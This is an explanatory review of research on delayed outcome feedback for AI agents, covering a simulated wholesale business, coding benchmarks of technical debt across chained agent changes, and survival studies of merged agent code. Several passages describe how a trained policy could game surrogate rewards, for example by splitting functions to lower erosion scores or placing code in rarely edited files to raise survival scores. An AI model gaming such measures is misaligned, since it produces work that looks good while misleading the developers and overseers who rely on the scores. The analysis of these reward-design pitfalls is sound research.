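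Bansal and colleagues replayed 50 cases in which a product had often been out of stock and GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written in its notes that it should order more. The models had raised their orders in only 8 of these cases. When the replay used the orders that the notes called for, the value of the business rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, a large gain for a wholesaler whose normal profit is about 3% of sales.

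### When better daily scores meant less profit

The researchers then tried to train open models to do better. In an early attempt, they scored only each morning's decision about how many onions to order, using a surrogate for its effect on the business. Training raised the daily scores, but profit over the 90 days fell. Bansal and colleagues don't report the size of either change.

The daily score counted each onion order separately, but orders in the simulated business affect other products and later days. Onions share trucks with other products, and suppliers charge extra for small deliveries. Onions left over from Monday take up space on Tuesday, and money spent on them isn't available for potatoes. The daily score rewarded large onion orders, and the warehouse turned away deliveries it had no room for. Scoring the whole quarter fixes this because the final profit reflects all of these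 costs.

Training a model to copy successful buyers also failed. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B on 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs in four businesses. When started from 24 simulations saved on the morning of day 60, the model ended 17 runs early with errors such as malformed commands, and it never beat the original buyer. One likely reason is that the records contained the buyers' actions but not their private reasoning.

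### Training from saved mornings

For the main experiment, the researchers used the newer Qwen3.8-27B and let it take over from other models partway through a quarter:

1. They picked a morning between day 60 and day 85 from an earlier run and restored the business to that point.
2. Qwen played the rest of the quarter four times, facing the same random events each time.
3. Each attempt earned 1 if it finished with more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise.
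4. Training strengthened the successful attempts and weakened the others.

Outcome feedback is delayed by 5 to 30 simulated days. As in GRPO, every decision in an attempt gets the same credit. If one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage is +3 and each failure gets −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, that morning provides no training signal. This happened in half of the 16 groups.

Rewarding the dollar profit directly worked worse, because a run that crashed counted as a loss of $65,000. Suppose one attempt crashes and the other three each lose $20,000. If each attempt is compared with the average of the other three, the ones that didn't crash each score $15,000 above that average, so training reinforces them even though they all lost money. With dollar rewards, the share of attempts that Qwen completed fell from 100% to 69% over the first four updates. With the simpler reward, it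 was still 94%. The two setups differed in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

The researchers kept a sixth business out of training and development, then ran Qwen on it for 12 quarters before and 12 after training:

| Sixth business | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Times it switched protection off, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters losing more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
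| Reasoning recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training made Qwen more consistent without noticeably improving its understanding of stockouts. The prompt for both versions included the rule that the best buyers protected every customer from the first day and seldom stopped. The researchers had worked out this rule from the records of the training businesses, so Qwen learned to stick to a policy that people had found for it.

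The average gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. The fall in severe losses, from three quarters to one, is also weak evidence on its own, because a split at least this uneven would occur 59% of the time if training had made no difference.

One supplier-shock quarter accounts for 60% of the total gain. Before training, Qwen saw a customer place a normal onion order after a short delivery and calculated that protection cost more than it saved. It then switched protection off 31 times in two days. Over the quarter, the wholesaler delivered 441 kg too little and lost $13,913. The trained version lost $3,182 in the same quarter.

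Keeping protection on then revealed a cash problem. The trained model held less than a day's stock on average, while deliveries took 1.3 days, so it made emergency purchases on 72 of 90 days. These cost $11,868 per quarter, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, and the trained model ran out of money for protection in 5 of the 12 quarters. About 90% of the emergency spending went on produce that it could have ordered earlier from a wholesaler on credit. The researchers suspect the cause was another rule in their prompt, which told the model to keep stocks low enough to sell before the shop cut its prices.

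### What the designers put in

The simulator can separate these causes because its designers wrote the rules. They took demand patterns from real shops and consulted wholesalers, but they decided how strongly customers would react to short deliveries. A model trained in SMB Bench learns the value of protecting against short deliveries under that rule. If real customers are more forgiving, the same precautions waste money, as they can in the simulator's normal quarters.

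The designers tried six delayed effects and kept only the two that cost an inattentive buyer at least 0.25% of sales in at least four of the six businesses. They dropped shorter shelf life, for instance, because it typically cost 0.20%. Keeping only the larger effects makes it easier to tell models apart, but small effects add up in a real company. Five effects of 0.20% would cost 1% of sales, a third of the wholesaler's normal profit.

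Replay can't reveal an effect that the simulator doesn't contain. If the wholesaler buys up the local market's onions at 6 a.m. most days, other shopkeepers may have none to sell. SMB Bench counts only the wholesaler's own gains and losses, so replaying any of the 90 mornings would leave this harm out of the score.

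## Coding benchmarks that continue after the first change

Building a coding benchmark requires less invention than building SMB Bench did, because open-source projects keep a record of every change their developers made. A researcher can restore an old version of a project, have an agent make one change, and then ask for the changes the project actually needed next.

Running a test suite once can't measure technical debt such as the copied tax calculation, because tests check what a program does, not how hard it is to change. The debt shows only when someone makes the next change. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, doesn't measure this because each task starts from code the project's developers wrote, never from the agent's own earlier patch.

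In newer benchmarks, when an agent finishes one request, a new session receives the next request and the agent's existing code, but no memory of the earlier session. In *FeatureArc* (2026), ten agents extended software features over 2 to 10 stages. They succeeded at the first stage 62.7% of the time, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked. In stages that followed a failure, the agents failed to notice the earlier error about 95% of the time.

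A fall like this could have causes other than technical debt left by the agents. Later stages may be harder, and an agent working through ten stages has ten chances to make an ordinary mistake. To isolate the effect of the inherited code, a researcher has to give the same agent the same task on two versions of the project.

### One task, two histories

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built the SWE-Maintain benchmark around this comparison. Its 100 episodes come from 50 Python projects, and each episode consists of three changes that the project's developers made. The agent gets a short instruction for each change, and hidden tests check the result. Before accepting an episode, the researchers replayed the developers' patches in order and confirmed that earlier tests kept passing, except where a later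 change deliberately replaced the tested behaviour. So if an earlier test fails during the evaluation, something the agent wrote caused the failure.

The agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' versions of the earlier changes and once from its own. Pan and colleagues ran five coding systems with two models each, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and collected 1,996 pairs of attempts at later tasks.

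Agents passed the new task's tests about 46% of the time when they built on the developers' earlier changes and 40% when they built on their own, a loss of 5.6 percentage points. All ten combinations of system and model did worse when building on their own changes. On the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, agents scored 1.8 points higher in the attempt that would continue from their own code. The loss grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third.

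When all the earlier tests must pass too, the loss rises to 14.0 points. The table divides the pairs by the state of the code that the agent inherited from itself:

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' history | All tests pass, from own history | Difference in points | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
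| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

The last row leaves out 28 pairs in which the agent's earlier work had already solved the next task or the researchers couldn't check whether it had.

Two-thirds of the repositories that agents inherited from their own earlier work already failed earlier tests. Nobody asked the agents to repair those failures, so it isn't surprising that so few attempts ended with every test passing. But the agents also did 7.6 points worse on the new task alone. Some of the inherited failures are arguably due to the benchmark, since 26% involved a missing name or a mismatched function signature, and some tests require the names that the developers chose. When Pan and colleagues looked only at inherited code that ran but gave wrong results, the agents still did 4.4 points worse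 on the new task.

An episode from the project python_unidiff shows how an old failure can cause a new one. The package reads diffs, which are text files listing the lines that changed between two versions of a file. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, works through two requests:

1. The first request is for a function, `from_string`, that reads a diff from a piece of text instead of a file. The developers had wrapped the text in `StringIO`, a Python tool that makes text behave like an open file. The agent instead splits the text into lines with `splitlines()`, which removes the invisible character at the end of each line. The hidden tests fail, but the agent never sees them.
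2. The second request is to let the package's main class, `PatchSet`, accept text directly. Starting from the developers' code, the agent uses `StringIO` and passes.
3. Starting from its own code, the same agent reads its earlier function and copies the line splitting into `PatchSet`. The new tests fail for the same reason as the old ones, and `from_string` stays broken.

This agent wrote the correct code when the example in front of it was correct, but it had used its own earlier mistake as the example for its next change.

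### When the inherited code passes

In the 619 pairs where the inherited code passed all its earlier tests, the agents did 2.7 points better when working from their own history (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt for later agents is mainly failing tests rather than code that is harder to maintain.

The interval rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point in how often all the tests pass. But on the new task alone, the difference was −1.1 points with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a modest disadvantage is possible. These were also the easier tasks. When agents started from the developers' code, they fully succeeded at 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% of the tasks where the agents' own code had already failed. Messy code might matter more on harder tasks.

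The changes were also small. The developers' typical patch altered 17 lines, and the typical project had 1,744, so two patches of that size leave little room to make the code messy.

The researchers also checked whether six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its size and complexity, predicted when the next task would fail only if it started from the agent's own history. None clearly did, but there were only 36 such failures. For one property, the number of other parts of the program that the change affects, the results were consistent with a typical increase being associated with anything from one-third lower odds of failure to more than five times the odds. That range is too wide to rule out an effect of structure.

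Longer sequences give a similar result. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains ended with every test passing, and 39% did so without any mistakes along the way.

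Most of that drop needs no debt to explain it. If each request independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance of 20 successes in a row is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

which is close to the 39% that Cuadron and Gupta observed. They then separated the effect of who wrote the code from the effect of mistakes in it. On code that had passed its hidden tests, agents succeeded about 1 point less often if an agent had written it than if the developers had. The difference was clear for only three of eleven models, at 3 to 4 points. After an unnoticed mistake, the next request failed 9 to 19 points more often than the same request did from the developers' code.

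### Measuring the structure itself

Other researchers have measured the code instead of the next agent's success, and they find that its structure gets worse. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write 36 programs from scratch and extend each one in stages, with 196 stages, or checkpoints, in total. One program searches source code. It starts with simple matching in Python files, then must handle JavaScript and C++, and later must recognise patterns in the code's structure. The instructions describe only what the program must do. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the first version has to remove them later.

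Orlanski and colleagues use two measures. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{|\text{wasteful lines} \cup \text{duplicated lines}|}{\text{all lines of code}}$$

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function $f$ gets a mass:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

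Here $SLOC$ is the number of lines of source code, and $CC$ is the cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function, which increases with every branch. Erosion is the mass of the functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160, and the small ones have 5 × 4 = 20 each. Erosion is 160/240, or 0.67. Splitting the large function into pieces with a complexity below 10 reduces erosion to zero, but the program behaves the same, so its test results don't change.

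| | Agents' programs | 473 open-source Python projects |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Structural erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

In one of the worst cases, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches instead of one shared helper. The levels in the table are easier to compare than the rates of increase, because a step means a whole new feature for the agents but the gap between two sampled commits for the human projects.

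No agent got through any program without failing a test. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. The average cost per checkpoint more than doubled from start to finish, but the programs also grew, so the increase isn't clear evidence of technical debt.

Orlanski and colleagues tested more directly whether poor structure was limiting the agents' performance by adding instructions to the prompt about which wasteful habits to avoid. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where every test passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If tangled code had been the main obstacle, cleaner code should have helped at later checkpoints. The extra instructions may have distracted the model from the task, which could have hidden a benefit. For most of the models tested, the prompt lowered the starting level of erosion but didn't stop its growth.

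In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents rewrite code that the project already contains, as in the invoice patch. After the first of five requests, 13.8% of their projects contained such a duplicate. After the fifth, 50.8% did, while the share of tests passed barely changed. A constant 13.8% chance per request would produce about 52% by the fifth, so duplicates seem to build up steadily. Finding the existing code was only part of the problem. The agents read nearly all of their own earlier functions, but the share they reused in places where the reference solution reused code fell from 83.9% to 69.1%.

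### Eight months of a project's history

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both broken tests and code structure. Each of its 100 tasks covers a stretch of a real project's history, averaging 233 days and 71 commits. An architect agent looks at the tests the code should eventually pass and writes up to five requirements, which a programmer agent then carries out. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

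A round's score $a_i$ is the share of the gap between the old and new versions that the agents have closed, measured in passing tests. It is negative if fewer tests pass than at the start. The overall score, called EvoScore, gives later rounds more weight:

$$\text{EvoScore} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^i a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^i}, \qquad \gamma \ge 1$$

If one model scores 0.6 in each of two rounds and another scores 0.4 and then 0.8, they tie at 0.6 when $\gamma = 1$. When $\gamma = 2$, the second model leads 0.67 to 0.60. The extra weight on later rounds is meant to favour code that stays easy to change, but it also favours any model that scores low at first and improves later.

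Chen and colleagues tested 20 models. Most got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression (a change that breaks a test that used to pass). Only two Claude Opus models avoided regressions in more than half. These figures probably overstate the problem for agents in normal use, because the rules barred the programmer from running any tests.

The researchers compared the models' code with the developers' on tasks that the models solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the developers on Pylint, a program that checks formatting and naming conventions, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that reflects deeper properties such as complexity. The models also changed fewer lines than the developers, while the agents in SlopCodeBench wrote bloated programs. The instructions may explain the difference, since the programmer in SWE-CI was told to make only necessary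 changes to an existing project, while the agents in SlopCodeBench had to design a program from scratch.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a larger comparison of code structure, with hypotheses but no results yet. Agents will re-implement fixes that developers made before 2021, drawn from a pool of 628,000 issues. Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, will compare the two versions, and the researchers will estimate how fast technical debt grows from release to release. Each agent will start from the developers' code every time, and the researchers will add up the differences, so the design can't capture an agent copying its own mistake, as happened in python_unidiff.

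### Can messy code be harmless?

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) conflicts more directly with Pan and colleagues' conclusion. The researchers removed function bodies in 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks and had agents rewrite them, keeping only rewrites that passed the project's existing tests. An agent then attempted the benchmark's original task, once on the rewritten code and once on the developers' code. In 12 of 16 comparisons, agents did worse on the agent-written version. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for the model GLM 4.7.

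Agent-written code can pass its tests and still make the next task harder. The usual measures of complexity mostly failed to explain when this happened, and differences in input checking and error handling were better clues. Suppose the original function rejects an invoice with no customer name, and the agent's version accepts it. If no test covers the missing name, both versions pass, and the difference causes trouble only when a later task relies on the rejection. This gap in the tests is more like the python_unidiff mistake than a tangled 240-line function.

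The different results may also come from the models. Patel and colleagues used models from 2025 and early 2026, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, while Cuadron and Gupta used mostly newer ones and found a gap of only about 1 point. Patel and colleagues' follow-on tasks also depended directly on the functions that the agents had rewritten, while 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain were unrelated to the earlier changes.

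The researchers disagree about structure largely because they measured different things. Erosion and duplication can rise without making the next agent fail, because an agent can reread a long function or correct both copies of a calculation. This extra work uses more tokens. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested this with six pairs of projects that behaved identically but differed in code cleanliness. Across 660 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 91.3% of tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones. On clean code it read 7.1% fewer tokens and went back 34% less often to files it had already edited. The difference in tokens ranged from 47% fewer to 44% more, depending on the task. Trivedi and Schmitt work at SonarSource, which makes the code checker they used to define cleanliness, so the company has an interest in the result.

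*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) also found an association between code quality and the number of tokens agents use to review code, across 465 agent-written changes. SWE-Maintain's results don't rule out a difference of this size. When agents succeeded from both histories, they used about 3% more tokens on their own code, with an interval from roughly 3% fewer to 8% more.

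A longer chain of requests doesn't necessarily make agent-written code a much worse base for later changes. Cuadron and Gupta's chains were 20 requests long, and agent-written code that passed its tests was still nearly as good a base as the developers' code, though many of their projects were small. None of these benchmarks tests thousands of changes to a large system. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports that agents sometimes need more effort for a milestone in a long sequence than for the same milestone on its own, and attributes this to rework as technical debt builds up. That comparison doesn't separate the effort of working around broken code from the effort of reading tangled code.

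In all these experiments, agents did the later work. People read code more slowly, so a tangled function may slow them down more. *Echoes of AI* (2025) is the closest test with people. In this randomised trial, developers working without AI extended programs that others had written with or without AI assistants, with no clear difference in efficiency. The result may not apply to code that an agent writes alone, because the programmers who used assistants could reject bad suggestions. No one has yet asked people to maintain the programs from SlopCodeBench.

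There is therefore strong evidence that undetected errors make later work fail, and fairly good evidence that code which passes thorough tests doesn't stop the next agent from succeeding. The evidence is much weaker on whether poor structure makes code much harder to work with, particularly for people.

### What more tests would catch

With the right tests, a judge scoring a single patch can detect many of the later problems in these benchmarks on the first day. Cuadron and Gupta found that, for all but one model, the most common cause of failure was breaking something the request hadn't asked the agent to touch. A company that keeps the tests from earlier requests can run them all in minutes and lower the patch's score immediately, without six months of records or a forecast.

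Catching mistakes in the new feature requires new tests. In python_unidiff, a test that read a multi-line diff from text would have caught the missing line endings before the agent copied its error. Someone other than the agent should write such tests, because agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of an unnoticed mistake.

A language model reading the patch is a poor replacement. When Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to review finished code, seven accepted 77% to 95% of wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of correct ones. A lenient reviewer would therefore give correct and wrong code similar rewards.

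Catching a mistake early seems to keep it from causing later failures. When the agents were told only that verification had failed, they repaired a third to a half of their mistakes in one round. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it did on code that had been correct from the start.

More tests would still miss requirements nobody has thought of yet. In another SWE-Maintain episode, from the project parse_crontab, the agent had to make old code run under Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers defined a replacement for the whole file. The agent changed only the places the task used, and its version passed the tests for that request and the next one. Later code from the project's history used `xrange` elsewhere in the file, and when the agent then worked on an unrelated request, 8 of 10 tests failed. No test could have run that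 later code at the time of the original patch, because it didn't exist yet. A judge who knew the project might still have preferred the developers' solution.

Tests would also miss the copied tax calculation, the growing main function and the extra tokens that agents use on messy code. A developer could look for these problems by having agents attempt several likely next changes on each version of a patch. One or two attempts might reveal a problem as large as the one in parse_crontab. Cuadron and Gupta found a gap of only 1 point, with success rates of 94% and 93%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the developer would need about 9,500 attempts on each version, which is far too many for scoring a single patch.

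The developer could instead add a measure such as structural erosion to the score, but this is a surrogate, and a policy can learn to lower it by splitting long functions into arbitrary pieces. In one of Trivedi and Schmitt's projects, the clean version moved work into helper functions around the main logic without simplifying the logic itself. The agent read 8% more tokens to make the same change in that version than in the other one.

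## What happens to agents' code after it is merged

Benchmarks can give an agent the same request on two versions of a project, but they leave out the people who would have to work with the resulting code. In real open-source projects, an agent proposes a change as a pull request, and if a reviewer accepts it, the project merges the new lines into the main version of the code. Several research groups have tracked such lines for weeks or months and compared them with lines from human pull requests. The groups disagree about which last longer, and much of the disagreement comes from how they count.

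### Survival curves and hazard ratios

These studies follow each line of code from the day it is merged until somebody changes or deletes it, much as a medical trial follows patients. Many lines are still unchanged when the study ends. Statisticians call these lines censored, because researchers know they lasted at least until then but not how much longer they will last.

Suppose researchers follow ten lines, and developers change two of them on day 30. Four others entered the study late, so the data on them stop at day 60. Developers change one of the remaining four on day 90. Three of the ten lines have changed, which suggests that 70% survive, but nobody knows whether the four late lines would have lasted to day 90. Leaving them out gives 50%, which ignores the 60 days that they did last. The usual survival curve, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each line for as long as the data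 cover it. It multiplies the shares that survived each change:

$$\left(1-\tfrac{2}{10}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}\right) = 0.60$$

A hazard ratio compares how quickly two groups leave. If developers change 10 of every 1,000 remaining human lines in a week and 15 of every 1,000 remaining agent lines, the hazard ratio is 1.5. A ratio below 1 means that agents' lines last longer. If the ratio stays constant, the two survival curves are related by

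$$S_{\text{agent}}(t) = S_{\text{human}}(t)^{HR}$$

So if 70% of human lines last a year, 59% of agents' lines do at a hazard ratio of 1.5, and 74% at 0.83.

### Three answers to one question

The ratio of 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93) comes from *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), which first appeared in January 2026 and was revised in November. The study followed 1,470 pull requests from agents and 1,332 from people until the end of 2025. Comparing lines only within the same project, it found that agents' lines lasted longer than people's.

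This result holds only if every pull request has the same weight. Rahman and colleagues use an invented project with 100 human pull requests to explain why weighting matters. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody ever changes. Developers have then changed 91% of the human lines but only 1% of the human pull requests. When the researchers gave every line in their actual data the same weight, the hazard ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference could be due to chance.

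*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every line that 182 projects added between May 2025 and May 2026. It found no clear difference between the rates at which agents' lines and human lines were changed (hazard ratio 1.11, 0.85 to 1.45), but agents' lines had a higher rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes (hazard ratio 1.49, 1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. At the end of the study, 75.8% of agents' lines were still unchanged, compared with 65.6% of human lines, but agents' lines tended to be newer, so developers had had less time to change them.

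Agents did worse in a third study, *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu and colleagues, 2026). It checked the first commit (a saved set of changes) in each pull request after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits kept all their added lines more often than commits by any of the five agents, although the differences were small.

### Eighty-eight analyses of the same lines

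The groups used different data and different methods, so their results alone can't show which caused the disagreement. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) therefore kept the data fixed and changed the method. It ran 88 analyses on the 854,139 lines that 2,802 pull requests had added to 215 projects. Half concerned Devin, an autonomous agent to which developers hand whole tasks, and the rest concerned four agents that people supervise more closely: GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. The analyses differed in how they tracked a line, which files they left out, whether they counted lines, pull requests or blocks of adjacent lines, and which edits counted as changes. Half of the 88 analyses compared code across all projects, and the rest compared it only within the same project.

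The researchers also calculated the uncertainty of each result in several ways, and the choice of method mattered most for Devin. In the project lingo.dev, an automatic style check was failing, so one commit restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. An analysis that treats lines as independent counts this single decision as 128 pieces of evidence that Devin's code doesn't last. Clustering the errors by repository (the store that holds a project's code) allows for lines that change together. In one comparison, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90, with an interval of 0.88 to 0.91 when lines were treated as independent and 0.43 to 1.89 with clustering.

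The table shows how many of the 22 analyses in each row found that agents' code lasts longer, found no clear difference, or found that it changes sooner:

| Longer / no clear difference / sooner | Lines treated as independent | Errors clustered by repository |
|---|---|---|
| Devin, across projects | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin, within projects | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |
| Supervised agents, across projects | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
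| Supervised agents, within projects | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |

Only three of the analyses that account for clustering found that Devin's code changes sooner. Rahman and colleagues tested whether chance could explain this by shuffling the labels on the pull requests 500 times and repeating the analyses. At least three analyses gave the same result in 35% of the shuffles. A researcher who treated lines as independent and compared across projects would probably have reported that Devin's code changes sooner.

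This doesn't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code, because only 31 projects contained both. With so few projects, the within-project comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about threefold or more.

A single pull request also had a large effect on Devin's result. It added 36,537 lines to the project pdfme, or 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the main dataset, and developers changed only 4.8% of them. Without this pull request, Devin's hazard ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.42. The ratio is 1.19 if every pull request counts once and 1.56 if every block of adjacent lines counts once. Calculations by line, pull request and block measure different things, and all are valid.

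For the supervised agents, 42 of the 44 estimates were below 1, and the number of "longer" results was well above what shuffled labels produced. Most of this effect comes from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same projects. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Keeping third-party and automatically generated files in the data lowered the supervised agents' ratio across projects from 0.89 to 0.38. Human pull requests had added 96% of the lines in those files, mostly in one bundled file, and projects often regenerate such files in bulk.

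The researchers then applied the other groups' methods to their own data. Like Xia and Miller, they found no clear overall difference within projects. The result for corrective changes depended on the method used to identify those changes. The researchers got a hazard ratio of 0.68 with keyword rules and 1.37 with language models that read the commits, though both results could be due to chance. For example, the keyword rules classified the restyling in lingo.dev as a bug fix because its message began with "fix", while two of three language models classified it as an improvement.

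This weakens Xia and Miller's finding without refuting it. They labeled commits with keyword rules, using a language model for unclear cases, and their labels matched a person's almost perfectly on 100 commits. A different kind of study, by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, also found more repairs to agents' code. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' pull requests had received a fix in another pull request, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Code from the agents of 2025 therefore probably needed somewhat more bug fixes than human code, but how many more is uncertain.

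The result of Popescu and colleagues looks weaker. A comparison across projects, using a similar method, showed that lines from Claude Code and Devin changed sooner than human lines, but lines from Copilot and Codex lasted longer. Within projects, the only clear difference was that Copilot's lines lasted longer. The earlier result may partly reflect which projects use which agents.

### When a line counts as gone

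All these studies need a rule for deciding when a line is gone, and simple rules can be badly wrong. If a developer moves a function to another file, the code is still in the program, but a basic comparison of the two versions shows a deletion. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, studied 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript projects, without separating agents' code from human code. Half of the lines are gone within 1.3 years if moving or rewriting a line counts as the end of it, but within 3.0 years if the researcher follows lines through these changes. Rahman and colleagues checked a tracker that relies on line numbers and found that only 36% of the changes it reported were real.

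Gurov describes ten such pitfalls, six of which were Gurov's own mistakes. In one, a database query omitted a table, so lines that somebody had already rewritten stayed in the data as surviving code for an average of 1,081 days. The results looked reasonable, and Gurov found the error only by comparing the query with the definition in the paper.

Another mistake was to treat all removals alike. Of the deleted lines, 45% were in files that developers deleted entirely. When several lines from one commit were later deleted, typically two-thirds of them were deleted together. Gurov trained models to predict a line's fate from what was known when it was added. Given two lines from the same project, the models correctly predicted which would be removed first about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For small local revisions, they were right 71% of the time. A removal is therefore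 better evidence of plans for a module or a project than of a line's quality.

Clustering also mattered here, because nine of the fifteen features Gurov tested for an effect on removal looked significant only when the analysis treated lines as independent. Gurov reviewed 22 published studies of how long pieces of code last. Twenty treated every ending as the same kind of event, and none clustered its standard errors.

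### Survival as a reward

A company could use survival as delayed outcome feedback, scoring each patch by the share of its lines that remain unchanged after six months. It would have to make the same choices as these researchers, and a bad choice would change what the policy learns to write, rather than just lead to a wrong conclusion that somebody can correct later. With Gurov's faulty query, for example, an agent would keep earning credit for lines even after people had to rewrite them.

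None of these studies trained an agent on survival, but they suggest what such training would favour. If every line counts equally, one huge addition that nobody edits, like the one in pdfme, can outweigh hundreds of small patches. Location also matters. In the re-analysis, developers changed lines in files that the pull request had created at 0.57 times the rate of other lines, and lines in test files at 0.59 times. In *Will It Survive?*, a model given only a file's size and recent history was better than models that read the code at predicting whether agents' files would change. A policy could therefore raise its score by putting code in new files where people rarely work, without writing better code.

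The best simple predictor of revision that Gurov found was a commit adding few lines to a file. A reward for survival might therefore penalize small repairs and also discourage an agent from building a feature in stages. When Devin changed its own code, it typically did so within three days. In 14 of 20 cases that Rahman and colleagues examined, it was continuing the original work or moving on to the next in a series of similar tasks.

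Better tracking would remove some of these errors, but it would not show why a line had lasted. Suppose three functions in a billing system are unchanged after a year. One calculates tax correctly thousands of times a day. Another exports invoices in a format that no customer uses. The third is so tangled that nobody dares to change it. All three get the top score for survival. It is even worse if the tax calculation was copied and somebody updates only one copy when the rules change, because the outdated copy then scores better than the corrected one.

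Changes to merged code are just as ambiguous, since developers often extend code because people find it useful. Counting only bug fixes helps, but nobody can fix a fault until someone uses the code and notices it, and security faults can stay hidden for a long time. Xia and Miller ran a program that searches code for security weaknesses and found 1.51 times as many serious warnings per line in agents' contributions as in human ones, even though the two kinds of code changed at a similar overall rate.

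The company could also use usage records to find code that nobody runs, and find code that people avoid by measuring how long the next change takes. Each measurement involves its own design choices, and the policy can learn to exploit it too.

### Only accepted patches have a history

Survival studies follow code that reviewers accepted, so their results depend on the reviewers as well as the agents. Suppose that 50 of 100 patches from agents are sound, compared with 80 of 100 from people. Reviewers accept every sound patch and catch 80% of the flawed ones:

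| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Sound patches submitted | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Patches merged | 60 | 84 |
| Share of merged patches that are sound | 83% | 95% |

The gap between agents and people is 30 points before review and 12 points after it. If reviewers caught 95% of the flawed patches, the gap after review would be less than 4 points. Two groups of merged patches can therefore last about equally long even if reviewers had to do far more work on one of them.

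Rahman and colleagues' counts imply that the projects they selected merged about 50% of agents' pull requests and 76% of human ones, so review filtered the two groups differently. People also repaired agents' work before merging it. In an audit of 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents, the agent alone made the substantive changes in 67%, an agent and a person both made some in 22%, and a person made all of them in 6%. If the company rewarded the agent whenever such code lasted, it would sometimes reward the agent for the reviewer's corrections.

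Some of Xia and Miller's results fit the idea that review hides differences. Agents' lines changed about 6% faster relative to human lines for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. The evidence is weak, because the result is barely significant and the six project characteristics they tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

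A company that trained only on merged patches would have no six-month outcome for the rejected ones. It could score them as failures, but then much of the reward would depend on the reviewer's immediate assessment. If it left them out, the reward would not account for the time spent reviewing bad patches.

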